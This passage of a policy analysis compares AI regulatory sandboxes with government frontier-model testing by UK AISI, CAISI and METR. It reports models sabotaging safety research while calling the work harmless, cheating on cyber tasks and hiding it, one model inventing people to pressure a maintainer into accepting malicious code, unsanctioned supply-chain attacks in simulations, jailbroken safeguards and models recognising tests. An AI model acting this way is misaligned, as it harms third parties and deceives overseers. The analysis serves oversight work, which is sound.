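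Any host therefore needs to start with no outside connection and allow each exception only for a specific reason. Someone other than the engineers who built the environment should check the isolation before a test and again after any change. The host can't rely on telling a model that it is in a simulation, or on the model noticing that it isn't. The host should also keep records that the agents can't alter, and hide any scoring information the agents don't need.

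Staff have to watch the test while it runs and have the authority to stop it immediately. Round-the-clock monitoring is expensive for a small organisation. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. At IFP's rate, five people would cost $1.75 million a year, more than a sixth of CAISI's annual allocation. A host could save money by running dangerous tests only in working hours, but long agent runs can continue through the night.

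The host also needs a plan that sets out who will contact the owner of an affected system, preserve the evidence and tell the developer if something goes wrong. A government institute may also have to contact foreign companies or police. If it has borrowed another organisation's computers, the agreement should specify who can shut the computers down and who is liable for damage.

Stricter isolation can make a test less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access. Testers can copy parts of the internet into a closed environment, but building and updating the copy takes engineers' time. Strict isolation still seems reasonable for the most dangerous tests, even if the results slightly understate what a model could do with internet access.

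Most sandbox trials don't need such strong protection. The medical-advice app can give a patient harmful advice, but it has no hacking tools, and the authority can limit the trial to a few patients with a doctor checking the answers. A product that can send emails, make payments or change records needs tighter limits on what it can access. But if the authority asked for the underlying model without safeguards, it would take on the same containment duties as UK AISI and would need five people to keep watch.

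## What sandboxes and government tests have found so far

Economists have studied how financial sandboxes affect the companies that enter them, but they looked mainly at funding rather than safety. AI sandboxes are newer and have mostly produced legal guidance. Government testers have published many measurements of what models can do, especially in hacking, but they find it harder to establish how a model behaves when it doesn't identify the situation as a test.

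### Funding after the UK's financial sandbox

The strongest evidence on sandboxes comes from the FCA's original scheme. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering it, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms, so a company with a 10% chance would have a 15% chance after entering. Entry also improved companies' survival rates and led to more patents.

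The FCA admitted companies at different times, which let the researchers separate the effect of entry from general trends. An earlier working paper from the same study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, uses data on capital raised between 2014 and 2019 by sandbox companies and a large group of comparable companies outside the sandbox. If investors had become keener on the whole industry in 2017, both groups would have raised more, and the researchers would not have mistaken the increase for an effect of the sandbox.

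However, the FCA chose which companies to admit, and a company with a good product and capable founders is more likely both to be admitted and to attract investors. Comparing admitted companies with similar outsiders accounts for differences that researchers can see, such as a company's age, but not for the quality of its founders. If the FCA had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery, which would make the comparison much more convincing.

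The sandbox may also affect companies that never enter it. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after one start-up took part, more companies entered the same industry and other start-ups there raised more money. If the sandbox caused this, Cornelli and colleagues probably underestimate its benefits, because the companies outside the sandbox that they used for comparison gained too. But the FCA may have admitted start-ups from industries that were about to grow anyway.

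In a student thesis covering 2013 to 2021, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found no significant relationship between sandboxes and outside equity investment in financial technology companies. This is weak evidence against the British results, because a sandbox admits few companies and its effect can be hard to detect in industry-wide totals. If participants received 5% of an industry's funding, a 15% increase in their funding would raise the industry total by only 0.75%.

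None of these results shows that customers were safer. Investors might prefer a company that has been through a sandbox because its product is better, or only because it seems more respectable. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* worry that sandboxes create a façade of legitimacy without dealing with systemic risk, and a rise in funding does not rule that out. A safety study would have to compare complaints, losses and compensation among customers of similar companies inside and outside the scheme.

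### What AI sandboxes have produced

AI sandboxes have had less time to produce results. In May 2026, when EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline for national sandboxes, only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox running, according to The Regulatory Review.

Spain started its AI sandbox before the AI Act required one. In 2025 the government chose the first 12 high-risk systems, from fields such as employment, biometrics and essential services. The companies worked through the Act's requirements with expert advisers, and the government used their experience to write 16 practical guides on subjects including risk management and human oversight. The guides could help many companies that never entered the sandbox, particularly while the EU's technical standards are late, but they don't show whether the 12 systems became safer.

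Norway's data protection authority publishes a report on each completed sandbox project. In one project, the country's labour and welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, so that caseworkers could avoid calling unnecessary meetings. The regulator concluded that the agency could probably use such predictions lawfully, but that it was much less clear whether it could train the model on past claimants' records. This was valuable because the agency learned about the problem before it built its service around the model.

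The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reached a more favourable conclusion about Yoti, a company that estimates people's ages from their faces. In its 2022 report, the regulator found that Yoti's method did not use the specially protected type of biometric data, because it did not identify anyone. Other companies could rely on the same reasoning. As in Norway, the regulator clarified how the law applied without changing it.

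The MHRA finished the second phase of the AI Airlock in May 2026, after 13 months. At least one product, Numan's weight-loss product, went through a simulation, although GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026) describes the phase as a real-world evaluation. The simulation helped to show where a wellness aid becomes a medical device, but it couldn't show whether the product's advice would help or harm actual patients.

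Companies in the second phase of the Airlock raised the problem that products can change after they go on sale, and the next phase will address it. The MHRA opened applications in October 2026 for trials of monitoring AI devices throughout their use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The government also accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. This shows that officials want to change the system, but it doesn't show how much they learned from the sandbox.

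Utah's agreements could produce better evidence about safety because they involve real patients. Doctronic's reports can show how often a practitioner overrules the software. Rare mistakes will be as hard to find as in the medical-advice app. Even after 300 renewals without a dangerous error, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100. The state would also have to follow similar patients who renew prescriptions the usual way for comparison, since doctors and pharmacists make mistakes too.

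The most visible change in Utah so far is that more companies have joined the programme, but this is poor evidence that the first trial worked, because a state might expand a programme simply to attract businesses. However, the office's research has influenced legislation. After the office studied mental health chatbots, Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' health information.

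Companies also choose whether to apply, and those with something to hide will probably stay away. A regulator can therefore see a careful company use AI safely under supervision, but learn little about how a careless competitor would behave unsupervised.

None of these trials measured the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model. A Norwegian project on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on OpenAI's models, came closest. A university wanted to know whether it could lawfully introduce the product. The 2024 report advised organisations to put their files and access rights in order before introducing it, because the assistant can search everything its user is allowed to open. The project did not examine whether the underlying model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon.

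### The first joint tests and the fixes of 2025

The British and American institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. In the British cyber tests, the model completed 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, compared with 29% for the best earlier model, though this was modest by later standards. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, so the safeguards could not be relied on to prevent its use for hacking.

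In the test a month later, o1 led the comparison models by 18 challenges to 14. It solved three that none of them had solved, all involving cryptography. Those three are more informative to defenders than the total because they show which skill has improved.

In 2025, government tests led AI companies to fix flaws in their systems. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. At Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI found problems serious enough that the company redesigned part of its safeguards.

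These repairs are the clearest evidence that government testing has made products safer. Without the tests, OpenAI's staff or an outside researcher might eventually have found the same flaws, but perhaps only after a criminal had.

The number of repairs doesn't show how many flaws remain. Two institutes that test the same product could estimate this by searching separately and comparing their lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one institute finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both institutes will tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find.

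In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, but it didn't say how many found a serious problem or led a developer to change a model. The total therefore shows that CAISI is busy and that developers cooperate with it, but not how much good the tests did.

CAISI has told the public more about Chinese models, which it can test without the developer's permission once the weights are available. In 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, its joint test with CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, so the British institute's participation makes the Kimi result more credible.

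British tests also show how soon open models catch up. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on its narrower cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February.

### Cyber tests of the 2026 models

UK AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Claude Mythos Preview took over one of these, called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, according to the institute. The three complete takeovers account for 96 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, just over half.

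The institute had already given Mythos Preview access to the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access.

The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment. It got stuck on the office computers before it reached that equipment, so the test provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

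In December the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Its designers had put the network through a security review and had not deliberately left a way in, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports.

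The table shows how much uncertainty comes from the small number of attempts. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result.

| Model | Cyber range | Complete takeovers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
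| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview achieved 3 takeovers and the later version 6, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had completed that range before.

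The Astra result is too consistent to put down to luck, but it has other weaknesses. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The head start is a particular concern because the test was meant to measure whether a model could find its own way in. Even so, a model that can break into a carefully designed network for $50 is alarming, and companies shouldn't wait for a perfect test before improving their defences.

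Progress has also been too fast for some of the AI Security Institute's other tests. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised its estimate to 4.7 months. According to the institute, leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on one unusual result. METR's data on software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

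Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the institute could no longer measure their limits properly. Its set had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. A model that could do a week's work might therefore get the same score as one that could do two days' work. The task lengths are also uncertain, because the institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest.

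UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models outperformed experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. However, a well-written protocol doesn't show that a beginner could carry it out.

### Tests of how models behave

A model's capabilities don't show how it will behave, so UK AISI tested whether models would secretly damage research on AI safety. It put pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with two older models, in 297 scenarios in which they worked as researchers inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research without prompting, according to UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*.

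The researchers also showed each model a record in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the work, and asked it to carry on. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after a record that included reasoning about sabotage, it discussed sabotage in its own reasoning but presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview's was so much higher.

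A model may never encounter such a record in real use, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often it would sabotage research. But companies increasingly have several models work on the same project, and one could take over a task that another had corrupted. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour, unless Opus 4.7 was simply better at noticing the test.

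Cheating is more common. UK AISI counted as cheating any attempt to solve a cyber task by breaking its rules or going outside its scope, such as looking up the answer or attacking the scoring software. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of the models tested, at 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), and Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher because the detection software could miss some cheating.

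Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. Models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Staff therefore read the records of the institute's published capability tests, and know of no successful cheating in those results. Reading the records takes time that testers may not have before a launch. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

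### The incident of July 2026

The most worrying behaviour appeared by accident in July 2026, when UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused.

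Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong in this way, compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often either model would attack someone. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

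The incident is still important evidence because it showed that a model could deceive real people without anyone asking it to. It also exposed a weakness in the institute's methods, since the agents had been misbehaving from 25 July, three days before staff discovered the problem. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

For its next test of this kind, the institute used language models to simulate the outside world, so that nothing the agent did could reach a real person. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the cyber safeguards off. The model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). It did so in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of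 UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

This was a much safer way to study the problem, and it gave OpenAI a warning before release. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model might attack a fictional person more readily than a real one.

### Models that recognise a test

All four models in the sabotage study could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when researchers asked them to. That doesn't prove that they noticed during the test itself or behaved differently because of it. But a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would have produced the same clean result.

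Suppose a model commits no sabotage in 297 independent scenarios. If it treated them all as real, researchers could be 95% confident that its true rate of sabotage in such situations was below about 1%. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only about 30 scenarios would be useful evidence, and researchers could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 10%. If it recognised all of them, the test would provide no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

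Making the scenarios more realistic is difficult. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity, even though staff had tried to hide this information.

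The problem has already led UK AISI and Anthropic to disagree about the July incident. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they differ on why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would be a welcome explanation, but if the newer models had only become better at recognising tests, the improvement might disappear in real use.

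Companies in sandboxes also know that someone is watching, so they may take more care than usual. A regulator can check for this after the trial by looking at complaints and injuries among ordinary customers. Testing institutes could similarly compare their predictions with records of how a model behaves after release, but they would need the developer's help to see those records.

Testers can also miss a danger because they didn't look for it. The sabotage study covered only research on AI safety, so a government can't infer from a clean result whether the same model would, for example, manipulate its users. An institute with only a few weeks before a launch has to leave most possible risks untested.

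### What METR could and could not rule out

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models not behaving as intended) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

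They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The report supports this with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and Anthropic's own tests of the current ones. Anthropic judges that two of the four show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

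Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If the chance that a model is misaligned starts at 50% and each of four lines of evidence divides the odds by three, the chance falls to about 1%. But if two of the four add nothing because they depend on tests the model recognised, the chance is still 10%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

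METR's reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for this purpose. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic promised outside evaluators wider access, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

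## What follows from a bad result, and who gets to know

METR's reviewers could tell Anthropic their concerns, but they couldn't make the company act on them. UK AISI and CAISI also can't make a developer act when a model does badly in their tests. A sandbox authority can stop a trial, but its power covers only the product in that trial.

### The same flaw in a sandbox and in a government test

Suppose certain wording makes a frontier model ignore its safeguards and recommend lethal doses of common medicines. A doctor working for an EU sandbox authority discovers this while checking the medical-advice app, and a UK AISI researcher discovers it in an unreleased version of the model that the app runs on.

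In the sandbox, Article 57(11) of the AI Act requires "adequate mitigation" of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act). The start-up might block every answer that mentions a dose, or have a doctor read each answer before the patient sees it. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the tests or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the AI Office.

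After a suspension, the start-up could still leave the sandbox, rebuild the app, complete a conformity assessment and start selling it. National regulators would keep their ordinary powers, which include ordering a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous product. Article 57(11) requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, so officials will probably try several fixes before they suspend a trial.

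The authority can do much less about the model, because its developer isn't taking part in the trial. Officials could warn the developer, but it might not reply, and other companies' apps that use the model might go on recommending lethal doses.

The UK AISI researcher would report the flaw directly to the developer, which could fix it for every product built on the model. The developer could also delay the release, or go ahead as planned. If it went ahead, the institute could publish its findings, but the developer might then be less willing to share its next model.

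OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI had warned it about the model's attacks in simulations, and the institute could not have prevented the release. Releasing the model with its cyber safeguards switched back on may have been reasonable, but the decision was up to OpenAI, which stood to profit from it.

American testers have no blocking power either, because Executive Order 14409 doesn't grant it. A sandbox authority therefore has firm control over a product that may have a few hundred users, while a testing institute can only advise on a model that may have hundreds of millions.

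### Two American releases that changed

Developers often fix the problems that government testers find, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Governments delay or restrict releases less often, but did so twice in June 2026.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the US government for about a month when it announced the model on 26 June. The company had expected to stagger the release, but not for the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July.

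OpenAI said the limit came from the government's request, not from any particular flaw, and described its cooperation as voluntary. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from network defenders and others. The objection is fair if defenders outside the first 20 partners needed the model urgently. But the delay was only 13 days, and it gave the partners time to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

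Anthropic had much less choice about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 only to selected partners with fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

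No government test had led to the order. American officials and UK AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, as had private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Together they spent thousands of hours on testing and found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

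The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers with the Amazon report could check its claim.

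Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view of the old safeguards makes the original order harder to justify.

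The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these two models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). These terms are close to a conditional licence, which the executive order had said it did not authorise.

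The legal basis for the controls was shaky. The department used an "is-informed letter", which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and treated remote use of the model by a foreigner as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but because the controls ended so soon, the lawsuit may never settle the question.

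Export law is also a poor tool for the purpose. It restricts foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationalities. Nor does it give the government an agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic argued that applying the standard used in its case to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can make its safeguards immune to every narrow jailbreak.

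### Who sees the results of a sandbox trial

When a sandbox trial ends, the company and the authority both have the exit report. Under Article 57(8), the Commission and the European AI Board, where member states are represented, can read it only if the company agrees, and confidentiality rules apply. The public can read it only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree.

Companies will be more willing to publish good results. Suppose a country runs 20 trials and finds serious problems in five. If 12 of the 15 companies with good results agree to publish, but only one of the other five does, the public sees 13 reports. Only one of the 13 (8%) describes a serious problem, although 25% of the trials found one.

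Two other rules partly make up for this. Each authority must send the AI Office and the Board an annual report that covers incidents and lessons learned, and must put the report or an abstract of it online. A participant that reuses personal data under Article 59 must let a short summary of its project be published, except for sensitive law enforcement and border control data. Neither rule guarantees that a reader can connect an incident with a named product, so a patient choosing a medical app might learn that one of last year's trials went wrong without learning which one.

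Norway's practice of publishing a report on every completed project is better, and an EU authority could come close to it by asking applicants to agree to publication before the trial starts. The authority could still remove trade secrets and personal data. Some companies would probably not apply, which is a drawback for a programme that needs participants, but those that did apply could no longer hide a bad result.

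### American secrecy in 2026

CAISI was fairly open at the start of 2026 but became much less so from May. That month, the Commerce Department's page announcing CAISI's new testing agreements disappeared, and its link then led to the centre's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News.

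In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Value The Markets, a less authoritative source, reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave the instruction on national security grounds. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

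The halt had at least one exception, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published that summer. Americans could therefore read their government's findings about a Chinese model's weaknesses, but not about the newest American models, which far more of them use.

The administration also withheld the voluntary framework it completed in August. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so officials were free to publish it. A White House official told Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

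The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a testing programme secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose a model and show them which attacks to try. Test questions have to stay private so that developers can't train on them. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model could aim to score just below it. Intelligence agencies can't share what they know about foreign hackers if the test might reveal how they learned it. Developers may also hand over more sensitive material if they trust the government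 to keep it confidential.

These arguments apply to test questions, unrepaired flaws and intelligence sources, but hardly to the rules of the process, such as how long a review lasts, how a company can challenge a decision and who can become a "trusted partner" with early access. An attacker would gain nothing from knowing that a developer has ten days to respond to a finding.

Keeping those rules secret does considerable harm. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the framework, which left allied governments unsure whether they could qualify for early access. A start-up building its first powerful model would not know what to prepare for, while its largest competitors had commented on the draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Chris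 McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, says the leaked parts of the framework don't seem to deal with many of the main worries about AI safety, but outsiders can't check this without the full document.

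UK AISI has found a workable compromise by publishing results, such as those for the two Astra models, while keeping many of its methods private. CAISI could do the same, and could delay a report until the developer had fixed any flaw. Officials could brief members of Congress privately on material too sensitive to publish. These briefings wouldn't help the public choose a product, but someone outside the administration would at least know whether the tests had found anything.

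### How independent the examiners are

A sandbox authority works closely with a company for months and may come to want it to succeed. Its officials also have a reason to go easy on the company when their own advice fails. If the recruitment start-up follows that advice and its software still discriminates against older applicants, an official who orders a correction has to admit that the advice was wrong. The promise not to fine companies that follow guidance in good faith is fair to the start-up, but it removes one occasion for examining the advice.

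EU law offers some protection, because national authorities must act impartially and an outside body assesses the conformity of some products. But a company that makes recruitment software usually assesses its own product, so the sandbox officials may be the only outsiders who look closely at it before people use it. An authority could reduce the risk by having one team advise participants and another decide on suspensions and later enforcement. A small country with too few experts for two teams could instead borrow a reviewer from a neighbour.

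Testing institutes have less reason to defend their own advice, but they need developers to keep giving them models. UK AISI found out in September 2026 how quickly a developer could withhold one. The institute also belongs to a government department whose ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, so it is not fully independent of politics.

Closer cooperation can increase this dependence. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic offered government evaluators a large amount of computing power and technical staff to work beside them. The offer is useful to a centre as small as CAISI because Anthropic's engineers can quickly explain why a model is misbehaving, but the engineers could also steer the evaluators towards a harmless explanation. Government staff should therefore choose the tests and write the conclusions without the engineers.

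In the United States, former officials said in November that CAISI reported informally to the White House, which may therefore now have more influence over the testers than any developer does. The director of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

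Supporters of the arrangement argued that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a warning from CAISI is more likely to change something if the president's staff read it. But this influence lasts only as long as the White House listens, and an informal arrangement leaves few records of who asked for changes to a report.

Political control can also be unfair to developers. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models two months after the White House removed a CAISI director who had worked at the company, and outsiders had no published test result to help them judge whether the danger was real. An independent tester could have made the order more credible if it was justified and harder to issue if it was not.

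The same problem affects the classified process under the executive order, in which the NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark exaggerated how well models could hack, the director who had approved that faulty standard would also be applying it.

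The federation wants the outside assessors to be research centres that are independently managed but work mainly for the government. Candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

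The proposal would deal with assessors' dependence on developers better than with their dependence on government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor that gets most of its income from the department might hesitate to tell the NSA's director that the benchmark is wrong. Congress could make such criticism easier by requiring assessors to send their reports to its intelligence committees as well, but the extra review would use up some of the 30 days the process allows.

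### Proposals to give tests legal force

Several proposals would turn voluntary testing into a legal duty. Anthropic supports one in principle. Even while objecting to the order against Fable 5, the company argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, which could be a serious weakness if developers could choose friendly or inexperienced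 evaluators. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court test would be very hard to pass. Suppose CAISI found that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. A judge might accept the finding and still decide that the danger was not imminent, because there was no known plan for an attack. By the time the government had evidence of a plot, the model might have been public for months. The same test would have protected Anthropic in June, since a jailbreak that exposed abilities already available from weaker models would hardly count as an imminent catastrophe.

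Whether a developer can release a model after testing depends on who has to prove what, and to what standard. Suppose testers conclude that there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously dangerous. If the government must show that danger is more likely than not, the developer can release the model. If the developer must show that the chance is below 1%, the same finding means it has to do more work. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic suggests that such cases will be common.

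Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader law a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training as well as examine finished models. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

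Evaluators inside a company would see problems earlier than testers who receive a model shortly before launch. The waiting period would also leave more time for testing and repairs than the executive order's 30 days. However, blocking a training run means judging a model that doesn't exist yet, so the government would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier versions. It would block safe models and allow dangerous ones more often than if it were judging finished models.

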